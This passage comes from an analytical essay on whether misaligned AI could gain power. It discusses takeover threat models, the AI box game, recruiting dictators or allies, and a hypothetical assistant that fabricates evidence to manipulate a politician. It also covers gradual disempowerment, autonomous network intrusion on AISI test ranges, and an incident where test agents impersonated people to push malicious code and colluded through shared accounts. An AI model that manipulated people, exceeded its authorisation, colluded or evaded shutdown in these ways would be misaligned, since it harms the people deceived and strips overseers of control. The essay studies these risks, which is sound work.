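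Later results therefore count against Barak and Edelman's pessimism about training AI on long tasks, but they fit the distinction between short-term and long-term goals better. METR found the clearest gains on tasks whose results researchers can check, which makes them short-term in Barak and Edelman's sense, however long they take. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily verify the answers, and cautioned that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

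METR also tested models on tasks that need more judgement. According to Newsroom America, it asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, when models a year earlier had been clearly below it, so AI's weakness at judgement may be temporary. Neither task is much like planning a company's next decade, which would take ten years to test fully.

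The two kinds of goal may not be clearly distinct anyway. Another reader of Barak and Edelman's essay pointed out that scientists also make long-term plans. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, but it wasn't obvious that his outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Many executives think mostly about the next quarter. If the reader is right, an AI that learns to run research programmes may also learn much of what it needs for long-range strategy.

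### From capability to power

Even an excellent strategist has to get somebody to adopt the strategy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and remained tools. They accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, but they think people can prevent capable systems from gaining much power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools than their ancestors, not because their bodies and brains are very different. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will make people more powerful in the same way, and that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help.

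Bostrom compares modern humans with other animals, while Narayanan and Kapoor compare them with their own ancestors. Both comparisons are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor's shows how much a species can gain from better tools. Bostrom's concerns what happens to a species when something else can make and use tools better than it can, a situation with no example in human history.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about adoption is stronger. They distinguish inventing a method from turning it into a product, and both from getting people to use it. Of about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A more complex tool, made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, looked accurate in testing, partly because one of its clues was whether a doctor had already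 prescribed antibiotics. When hospitals used it, it missed two-thirds of cases.

Companies also have to reorganise before they can benefit from a new technology. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

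Narayanan and Kapoor think people's caution about giving AI more power protects them from misaligned AI. If a robot stole paperclips because it had been told to fetch some as quickly as possible, people would stop using it long before they put it in charge of a factory. This caution should catch an AI that misunderstands its instructions, but it is less likely to catch one that deliberately behaves well in tests until it has more power, as in the secret phase of Bostrom's scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", and point out that developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to look for signs of it. Bostrom doubts that these advantages would be enough against a system much more intelligent than its examiners.

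Adoption can also be slow on average but fast in a few important places. The companies that build AI are among its keenest users, and Newsroom America mentions a METR study suggesting that AI may have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If AI takes over AI research before anything else, the caution of hospitals won't slow it much. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because so much of it is secret, although an AI with control of weapons would have an obvious route to power. Adoption rates also cover only the work that people choose to give AI, so slow adoption wouldn't limit a system that breaks into a network.

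*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. That seems right. Electricity also spread slowly, but an AI might hide its faults from inspectors, which an electric motor cannot do.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and a rule that each system gets only the access it needs to having a person approve everything an AI does. They think the person would usually end up approving actions without properly checking them, or the company would lose business to a less careful rival. An AI under the controls they prefer would take many actions directly, without anyone approving each one. People would stay in charge by setting its limits and stepping in when something went wrong, so they would need to notice when it did.

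People would also need to resist if an AI tried to persuade them to relax its limits. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Barak and Edelman compare persuasion to getting a dog to give up a bone.

### Checkpoints

A more general argument for human control is that a takeover would have to pass many points at which people could stop it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) assembles this argument from several writers. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on malevolent doomsday computers was "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would need humans to supply energy and chips, much as humans need plants to supply oxygen, and so would try to preserve humanity. It could do without people only in a fully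 automated economy, and people would have many chances to reconsider before creating one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked whether humans wouldn't notice that an AI was trying to wipe them out, and then turn off the computers. By 2023 he was saying that AI did pose an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.

Swoboda and colleagues turn these remarks into a formal argument with five checkpoints. People can choose whether to build a superintelligence, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to give the AI access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether to shut it down. If people can intervene at each checkpoint, they can prevent a catastrophe.

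Having several checkpoints helps a lot if they fail independently. If people had only an even chance of stopping a dangerous AI at each one, it would get past all five about 3% of the time. But the same mistake could cause several failures. People who wrongly believed that an AI was safe would have little reason to restrict its resources or turn it off. Some checkpoints also have nobody in charge. Thousands of companies would each replace some of their workers, with none responsible for the total, and no parliament is likely to vote on whether to have a fully automated economy.

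Swoboda and colleagues have little faith in any checkpoint that comes after a superintelligence is built. They argue that it could make money on financial markets, shape public opinion, and obtain weapons by hacking. It could prepare for a shutdown by storing copies of itself in many places, or by becoming so embedded in power grids and banking that turning it off would cause widespread disruption.

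This reply is more convincing about money and computers than about physical resources. Swoboda and colleagues infer from a superintelligence's general ability that it would probably find ways to get resources without human help. But an AI that made money on the stock market would still need someone willing to repair a turbine for pay. Richards and colleagues are right that an AI would depend on people for such work until it had machines that could do it. Cotra expects that within about ten years, and Lee expects it much later. Richards and colleagues are less convincing when they expect this dependence to keep people in control, since an AI could preserve the workers it needed and still hold power over them.

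Swoboda and colleagues are more hopeful about the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all, because people would make it before there was a superintelligence to oppose them. People would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to prevent anyone from doing so, and both are difficult. New abilities have surprised developers before, and methods for explaining how a model works can produce plausible but false explanations. Companies also have commercial reasons to play down the risks. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined.

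That refusal concerned a voluntary pause, so it doesn't show that governments couldn't enforce one. METR's measurements might also give governments some warning, which they didn't have before the earlier surprises. But they would have to decide quickly. If horizons keep doubling every four months, a government that took six months to rule on a model would announce its decision when the newest models had horizons nearly three times as long.

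## The case that acting through people would be enough

An AI's need for human help restrains it only if the people it needs are likely to refuse, and some researchers doubt they would. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, accept that a rogue AI would depend on human labour and industry until robots could take over the work. They still think it could gain great power, for example by covertly influencing world leaders or paying companies to act for it. It could then use its influence to get more data centres, weaker regulation and better robots, and so need people less and less.

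If they are right, and factories will need humans for decades as Lee estimates, the period of dependence would be longer but not much safer. But the argument needs an explanation of why people would cooperate. An AI might persuade or recruit them one at a time, or give such good advice that leaders stop checking it. People might also hand over their decisions without prompting.

### Talking a gatekeeper round

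In 2002, Yudkowsky devised a game to test whether people could safely keep a superintelligence on a sealed computer. One player plays an AI that can only exchange text messages with the other player, the gatekeeper. They talk for at least two hours, and the AI wins if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets it out. Yudkowsky played the AI twice that year, promising to pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if he failed. Both gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games for much higher stakes, winning the first and losing the other two.

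The gatekeeper can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and can drop out of character. The person playing the AI can't offer real money or win by a verbal trick. In other respects the rules favour the AI. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, has sole power over the release, and can't consult friends. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one, and both players then assume that the cure works.

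Three wins in five games are weak evidence about real gatekeepers, who would have more to lose than a bet, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The players also agreed never to reveal what they said. Yudkowsky wanted to stop onlookers from insisting that they would never have fallen for his arguments, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from judging whether those arguments would have worked on somebody guarding a real AI.

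In games run by other people, the AI player has sometimes won and sometimes lost. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, by Tuxedage, describes beating a gatekeeper, while *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* describes losing to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. A commenter on the second post said they would tell a real AI that its argument sounded plausible, then sleep on it and ask some other smart people. Yudkowsky's rules make this useless in the game, because when a gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can immediately say that the week is over.

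The games therefore suggest that some people who feel sure they would refuse can change their minds within hours, even when the other player is only human. They provide little evidence about an organisation in which several people have to agree. Yudkowsky proposed a version with a committee of gatekeepers, but said he didn't have time to run it. A real AI would also have options that his rules exclude, such as bribing a night janitor with a phone, or offering the gatekeeper a useful machine whose blueprint contained a way for the AI to escape.

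Companies now routinely connect their AI systems to the internet, so a misaligned AI might never have to persuade anyone to give it access to the outside world. It could look for people who already wanted something it could offer.

### Recruiting allies

An AI could gain as much from one powerful ally as from many ordinary ones. Bengio and colleagues point out that in a strongly hierarchical government or company, an AI has to influence only the leaders, because they direct everyone else. It might offer a dictator technological or political advantages in return for help, and use hacking to get money or blackmail material. The dictator wouldn't have to want an AI takeover, or even believe one was possible. He might see the AI as a tool for defeating his rivals.

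Such a ruler would also remove many of the gatekeepers listed in the bridge table. If he ordered a data centre and a power station to supply it, the planning office and the landowners would have little say. Bengio and colleagues think autocracies are more likely than other governments to make mistakes that help a rogue AI, because they lack checks and balances.

An AI that had no dictator to act through could try to create one. It could support several ambitious politicians at once and put more effort into whichever of them made progress. Most would fail, but the AI could keep trying if it had enough time and money. Human revolutionaries have sometimes taken over countries without superhuman help, which suggests that an AI might need to be only slightly better at politics than the best humans. But rivals and officials learn from new tactics and resist them, and even a dictator has to keep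 enough of these people on his side. The heads of AI companies may be easier targets, since they can give an AI more computing power and already have reasons to think well of what they built.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) looks for a historical precedent in the European conquests of the early 1500s. In his account, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, while the Aztec empire had several million people. He took the emperor hostage and ruled the capital through him until the inhabitants rebelled and drove the Spaniards out. Cortés then allied with the Tlaxcalans, a neighbouring people who resented Aztec rule. When he attacked the capital again in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% or less of his army.

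Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire with 168 soldiers during a civil war, captured the emperor, and later governed through puppet rulers. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and some of his opponents had more cannons than he did. He still seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean within about seven years, and like Pizarro, he had local allies.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes take over large regions with technology and diplomacy that are better, but not vastly better, than its opponents'. He suggests imagining a war between humans and "humans-with-AI-advisers". After the war, the advisers turn out to be in charge, and they use the people who obey them to put down everyone else. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey.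 A conqueror can start small, because each victory brings allies for the next battle.

Kokotajlo says that he isn't a historian and that these cases don't prove anything about AI. He also picked successful conquerors. Asked about failures, he guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas without finding much before dying of starvation or something similar, and said he didn't know the full answer for the rest of the world. Smallpox helped Cortés, and a plague had weakened the Incas, though Afonso succeeded without either. A commenter on the talk added that the Spaniards at first left most local rulers and tribute systems in place, and took a very long time to gain more direct control.

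The conquests are better evidence about how people respond to a powerful newcomer than about an AI's chances of success. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to want the Aztecs gone, and may well have thought they were using Cortés. The Spaniards later broke treaties with their allies. People wouldn't face an AI as a single group either. A government losing a war might accept help from an AI that every other government had refused, and it wouldn't have to be foolish or deceived to do so.

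### Trust earned by good advice

Anyone the AI tries to recruit might report it. Bengio and colleagues suggest that it could reduce this risk by building trust before trying to manipulate anyone. It might then nudge a person towards one of two options they were already considering.

People who worry about this kind of influence give the example of a busy politician whose AI assistant tries to turn her against a longtime aide by mentioning that the aide seems to be working against her. The assistant has an excellent record. She once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The assistant then spent hours helping her limit the political damage.

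Over the next month, other evidence appears to confirm this. Her chief of staff remarks that the aide has hardly been at work. A think tank publishes graphs showing that his foreign policy advice has often been wrong. Constituents write to demand action on the issue he told her to ignore. She asks the assistant for evidence in his favour, and it gives her the weakest arguments available. She doesn't know that the same AI fabricated the think tank's report and wrote many of the letters.

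The politician goes wrong by counting one source several times. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the aide is disloyal, and sees six pieces of evidence, each three times as likely to appear if he is disloyal as if he isn't. If the six are independent, the probability rises to 88%. If they all repeat a single report, it should rise only to about 3%. If the AI would have made the same accusation whether or not it was true, the probability should stay at 1%. A dishonest human aide could tell the same lie but would find it much harder to supply the other five sources.

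An assistant from another company might expose the lie, but only if it had access to the evidence and a reason to speak up, and if the politician believed it over the assistant that had served her well. The two assistants might also be colluding. If she responded by giving up AI advice, she could lose to opponents who still used it.

This story is close to a worst case, since it assumes a badly misaligned AI, with copies throughout the government working together and no safeguards against them. But the assistant doesn't need astonishing eloquence. It couldn't convince her that one plus one is three, but a falling-out with an aide is plausible, and the assistant has told her many surprising things that turned out to be true. The danger comes mostly from the temptation to defer to a very competent adviser, and it is hard to avoid because she uses the assistant for its competence.

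### When the adviser effectively decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of how an adviser can gain real authority while somebody else keeps the formal authority. In one example, shareholders have limited control over a board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. People at each level could overrule the level below, but they often know too little to see a reason to do so.

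In the model, a leader and an adviser consider several projects that look identical at first. At least one of them would be very bad for the leader, and at least one very bad for the adviser. The leader investigates and, with probability E, learns exactly what every project would be worth to her. Otherwise she learns nothing. The adviser investigates in the same way and succeeds with probability e.

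If the leader's investigation succeeds, she chooses her favourite project and can ignore the adviser. If only the adviser's investigation succeeds, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it, because a project she picked blindly could be much worse. If both fail, they do nothing. The adviser therefore effectively decides when only his investigation succeeds, which has probability (1 − E)e, where E is the leader's probability of success and e is the adviser's.

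| | Leader decides | Adviser effectively decides | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed leader, good adviser (E = 0.8, e = 0.9) | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Poorly informed leader, excellent adviser (E = 0.1, e = 0.99) | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

The leader signs every decision in both rows, but in the second row she controls only one in ten of them. Nearly all of the difference between the rows comes from her ignorance. If she had an 80% chance of understanding her options without help, even the excellent adviser would effectively decide only about 20% of the time, and if she always understood them, a superintelligent adviser would have little real authority over her.

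A better adviser gives the leader less reason to investigate projects herself. In Aghion and Tirole's model, α measures how closely the adviser's interests match hers, and e is the probability that the adviser learns what the projects are worth. If her best project is worth B to her, the adviser's favourite is worth αB to her on average. She can therefore expect αeB from relying on him, so a successful investigation of her own would gain her only (1 − αe)B. She investigates until the added burden of a little more effort would equal the expected benefit.

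Suppose the cost of investigating is BE²/2, so her best choice is E = 1 − αe. If α is 0.9 and the adviser succeeds half the time (e = 0.5), she chooses E = 0.55, and he effectively decides about 23% of the time. If he improves to e = 0.99, she lowers E to about 0.11, and his share rises to 88%. Her sensible response to better advice has put her roughly in the second row of the table.

A leader can sensibly accept the adviser's advice even when their interests differ a lot. Suppose α is only 0.2 for the leader in the second row. If she acted only when her own investigation succeeded, she would get 0.1B on average, before the cost of investigating. If she also approved the adviser's proposals when she knew nothing, she would get about 0.28B.

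Aghion and Tirole show that leaders also lose real authority when they have too many subordinates to supervise or too little time to decide. They give the example of outside examiners, who usually have to accept a doctoral thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. An adviser may also have reason to keep the leader uninformed. In the model, he gains from helping her investigate only if her favourite project would give him more than a fraction e of the benefit he would get from his own. When e is 0.99, almost any difference in their interests makes him withhold information.

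The model assumes that α is positive, meaning the adviser's favourite project is good for the leader on average, and that she knows how good. A misaligned AI might violate both assumptions. It might give 99 pieces of advice worth one unit each and then a hundredth that did 1,000 units of harm. The average value would be about minus nine, and a leader who knew this would do better to ignore the AI completely. But by then she would have seen only the first 99, which would give her good reason to trust the next one.

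Aghion and Tirole also note that the leader in their model can protect herself without knowing which project is best. If some projects would harm her and the adviser can supply evidence that she is able to check, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled those projects out. This would help with a bridge, whose load calculations another engineer can repeat, but less with a ten-year strategy, which Barak and Edelman think nobody can judge with confidence in advance.

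### Handing decisions over

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, takes this kind of dependence to its extreme. In the darker of its two endings, a misaligned AI advises the company that built it and the US government. People could overrule it, but they find its advice too useful to ignore. Competition with China becomes a reason to give the AI more freedom and to build robots quickly. The AIs kill humanity only after the robots can do the work people used to do. The story illustrates how an AI could act through people for years and then directly, though it isn't evidence that events would go this way.

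An AI might not have to plan any of this. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control through many small, reasonable decisions to replace human work with AI. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If they no longer needed people, people would lose the power to refuse. For example, a government that got most of its revenue from automated companies would have less reason to worry about a strike or to keep its citizens educated.

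*Gradual Disempowerment* quotes an account by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell of how competition could drive this. Companies automate their internal work to operate faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals are faster too. Eventually the automated industries can sustain one another without any humans. No step looks like an attack. A manager who automates an accounts department isn't failing as a gatekeeper, since the decision may be a good one for the company.

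This is a serious problem for Richards and colleagues' view that an AI's dependence on people would protect them, because here that dependence gradually declines. But the process may not continue smoothly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. AI progress needs chip factories, electricity and investors, which all do better in a stable society. Millions of people who had lost their jobs could also vote for restrictions while their votes still counted. They would have to act before the economy could do without them, and they might not agree on when that would be.

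*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar threat model without claiming that it is likely. Institutions let AI make more decisions because it seems cheaper or better, until it has replaced some board members, policymakers and military commanders. The AI's work and records then become too complicated for people to check, so the institutions bring in AI auditors. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, E falls further each time, because people rely on one AI's audit to decide whether to trust another AI.

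### Could leaders refuse to delegate?

One objection is that leaders like being in charge and can say no, as Barak and Edelman expect company boards to do. Governments can also refuse on everyone's behalf. Bernardi and colleagues suggest keeping AI out of certain important roles until it has proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of new drugs. They also cite a 2023 US Senate bill that would have required humans to make any decision to launch nuclear weapons.

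Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reply that competition could force leaders to delegate even if they prefer not to. A company that waits for a human decision may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and the same pressure can affect a whole economy. They think this pressure is perhaps strongest in military uses. A commander who wants to approve every shot may not have time if the other side's drones choose their own targets.

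This reply depends on what AI can do. Growiec and Prettner describe AI that performs every economically valuable task better than humans, so a human decision-maker only causes delay. Until AI can do that, a company might gain more from a manager who catches an AI's mistakes than it loses by waiting for her. Competition also matters less where one authority sets the same rule for everyone. A hospital can't win patients from its rivals by letting AI prescribe drugs if the law requires a doctor's signature. Rival armies have no such authority, so they would need an agreement that each side could verify.

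But a rule requiring a signature protects only formal authority. The leader in the second row of the table never delegated anything, and the adviser still effectively made 89% of the decisions. To keep real authority, she would have to spend time and money finding things out for herself, even when the adviser had been right for years and the effort seemed wasted.

Sharing the decision among several people could reduce the adviser's control. If ten officials with the same interests each had an independent 10% chance of understanding a proposal, and told one another what they learned, the chance that at least one understood it would be about 65%. The excellent adviser would then effectively decide about 35% of the time instead of 89%. But the officials' chances wouldn't be independent if they all read summaries by the same AI. Aghion and Tirole find that when several owners share the gains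 from a project, each has less reason to investigate it. Under some assumptions about the cost of investigating, the adviser then has more control than under a single owner.

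## What AI can do without anyone's consent

An AI that could do everything itself wouldn't have to persuade officials or earn their trust. No AI is close to that, but by the end of 2026 some could do a great deal on computer networks without anyone's consent. They were much less capable in business, and they still relied on people for almost all physical work.

### Breaking into a defended network

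The best evidence about hacking comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI builds simulated company networks and has models attack them without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on one of these networks from start to finish. The network was small and weakly defended, and AISI had deliberately left a way in.

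The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) hardest network so far, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberate way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the typical times and costs.

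| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five-hour run in Constantin's headline was the fastest, and a typical run took about three times as long. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also objects to news stories that compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent making Zero Energy, since building a test and passing it are different jobs. But AISI gave the models only a goal, and they did original security research to reach it, something AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks.

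AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit these models' help with hacking, so members of the public couldn't expect the same results. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several other caveats, including that the computers lacked the latest security updates and that the network, unlike most companies' networks, had no cloud services or real users. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, so they effectively started as intruders already inside the network. The result is therefore better evidence of what they can do inside a network than of whether they can break into one. AISI plans to test the two separately.

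Zero Energy had automatic defences but no security team, which is the most important caveat for the question of consent. In a real company, that team would be the nearest thing to a gatekeeper. It can't refuse entry to an intruder it hasn't noticed, but it can cut the intruder off later, and fifteen hours is a fairly long time in which to notice. Real defenders don't always notice, however. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into several outside organisations in 2026, and two of the three that Anthropic's models entered had not detected it, according to Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

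Any defence that relies on the current limits of AI may also go out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt on Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, never failed. AISI had expected the network to stay difficult for some time. It considers the results a lower bound and thinks bigger budgets or better supporting software could improve them.

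### The maintainer who refused

An AI that is good at hacking can still turn to people when it gets stuck. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute gave seven models a hacking challenge and internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort.

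In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project. Volunteers and companies can propose changes to such projects, but a maintainer decides which to accept. The agent invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer into approving its code, but the maintainer refused.

This tested a gatekeeper more realistically than Yudkowsky's game did, because the maintainer was responsible for a real project and had code to inspect. That code was malicious, however convincing the invented people were. The safety inspector on the town's bridge would have had a harder job, because inspecting a sound bridge wouldn't reveal why an AI wanted it there.

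This was only one refusal. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but says that several cases came close to success and that preventing it depended on people being vigilant. A more capable agent might write code whose purpose was harder to spot, or approach many projects until it found a careless maintainer.

The agents' unauthorised behaviour began on 25 July, but the first alert didn't come until 28 July. It came from AISI's general security monitoring, since nobody had set up monitoring to watch the agents as they worked. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the shutdown gave little protection because it came three days after the behaviour began.

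One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Karnofsky's takeover argument assumes that AIs would cooperate with each other against humans. Some of these agents cooperated without anyone telling them to, but they all had the same task, so this is much weaker evidence that AIs working for rival owners would cooperate.

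AISI doesn't know whether the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It hadn't told them to avoid deception, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions implied that the challenge had no permitted solution. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. They all seem to have been trying to finish the task. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* draws a similar conclusion about the break-ins at outside organisations, and reports that one model ended its attack when it realised that it had strayed from the exercise. These cases suggest that an agent can deceive people with no aim beyond the job it was given, and they provide no evidence that the models wanted power.

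Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The report appeared in February, before any of these incidents, and its point about access is less reassuring after the results from Zero Energy. Its point about shutdown has held up better, since AISI ended the July runs without difficulty.

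### Running a shop

An AI that can hack might steal money, but people have already given money to some AIs. Luna, the AI manager that recommended dismissing an employee for lateness, works for Andon Labs, a start-up that opened the San Francisco shop in April 2026. Luna received $100,000 and used it to sign a lease, haggle with suppliers and hire staff, according to the podcast episode *World's first AI store manager*. Andon Labs also leased a café in Stockholm and handed it to another agent, Mona. Mona had a budget and full authority over the café's operations, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

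With that sort of authority, an agent can spend money directly, because nobody has to approve each order. But the company that granted the authority can take it back. Andon Labs, for example, could close the café at any time.

Earning money has proved harder than spending it. By September, Luna's shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's account of a reporter's visit, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). PYMNTS reported more favorably on Mona's café, but only two weeks after it opened, when some customers may have come out of curiosity. Neither business is a fair test of commercial skill. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop except to advertise Andon Labs, and a business that exists for publicity can be useful to its owner even while it loses money.

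The agents' mistakes are more informative than their accounts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna forgot a staff policy it had written and that somebody had to remind it before the dismissal. Pandey notes that AI agents have difficulty acting without direct prompts. According to Slashdot, an AI-run vending machine that Andon Labs had worked on earlier went bankrupt after journalists talked the AI into giving away its entire stock. This is the reverse of the worry that an AI could persuade a gatekeeper to do almost anything.

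Forgetfulness and gullibility would seriously handicap an AI in a long secret plan like the one Bostrom describes, but they matter less for an AI that needs only a modest amount of money. Luna's starting budget would pay for nearly 600 successful runs on Zero Energy at the median cost. An AI could also earn money in better ways than running a shop, such as writing software.

Hired labour is also easy to get in small amounts. AI agents can already pay strangers on RentAHuman to run errands, and an agent called Luna has employed shop staff. Nobody has yet shown that an agent can manage a large workforce for years, or keep workers once they learn what their work is for.

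### Robots that break down

An AI would need far fewer employees if it had capable machines. In a debate with Lee, Cotra says that, as she understands it, manufacturers are producing thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. Both agree that these robots aren't very useful yet.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are the main problem. A robot can dance fairly easily, which is hard for many people, but it has difficulty picking something up without crushing it. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can apply the right force. A human body can also work for decades and heal its own cuts, while an expensive prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. For most factory jobs, it is cheaper to bolt a simpler robot to the floor and have a person bring it the parts.

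Production could still grow quickly. If manufacturers made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years, and would pass 100 million in the fourteenth. This is similar to Lee's estimate that it would take ten to twenty years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. The main disagreement is about when to start counting, because Lee doesn't think a good enough prototype exists.

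The number of robots at work would depend heavily on how long each one lasted. In the tenth year of doubling, manufacturers would make about 5 million robots. If each lasted a year, about 5 million would be at work, but if each wore out after a week, there would be only about 100,000, and people or other robots would have to keep replacing them. Production figures alone are therefore a poor guide to how much human labour an AI could do without.

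A superintelligence might get more out of existing robots. In an interview introduced by Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagines superintelligences in a data centre controlling today's best robots as they weld and build. He expects enormous pressure to do this, because whoever built a robot economy first would gain great economic and military advantages. An AI might therefore get its robots from people competing with each other, without seizing any factories.

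A superintelligent AI might use laboratories to get around the limits of clumsy robots, but it would probably still need people, at least at first. In the laboratory route Cotra imagines, superintelligent systems direct humans as well as robots.

### What RAND thought an AI would need

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the US research organisation RAND, examines whether an AI that was trying to kill everyone would be physically able to, and sets aside whether one would try. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes how a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it with scenarios involving nuclear war, disease and climate change.

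*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report, found that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. It found that disease was a plausible threat, but people would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find a way to reach them. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. Ordinary global warming wouldn't cause extinction either. A few hundred million tonnes of much more powerful greenhouse gases would, but the AI would have to get them made without international monitors finding out.

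The researchers concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would have to aim for extinction and control the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants. It would also have to persuade people to help, while hiding what it was doing for long enough. And it would have to keep operating without people, because it would still have work to do after society had begun to collapse. If it lacked any of these, its plan would fail.

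RAND's imagined AI thus acts through people first and does without them later, much as the AI does in Bostrom's scenario. The Sociable, a technology news site, comments that much of what the AI would need involves direct human help, naivety or stupidity. The evidence from 2026 is stronger for some items on RAND's list than for others, and no AI can yet keep going without people. Zero Energy suggests that AI could soon gain control of some physical systems, but only those that a computer network can operate. The agent that tried to deceive a maintainer failed at persuasion and left enough traces for AISI to find it.

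*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI would take control first. After that it would be in no hurry, because people would probably never regain control, and it could order some of them to kill the rest. This answers the point about survivors well, because a remote island community that could outlast an epidemic couldn't hide for centuries from something that controls the rest of the world. The reply is less helpful on how an AI would take control, which is the step that doubters question.

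A takeover would also require less than the extinction RAND studied, because an AI could hold power over people while it still needed their work. To take over, it would mainly need two of the abilities on RAND's list: to control important physical systems, and to persuade people and hide its plans. So the study gives some reason to doubt that AI could easily kill everyone, but much less reason to doubt that it could take over.

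### How many people an AI still needs

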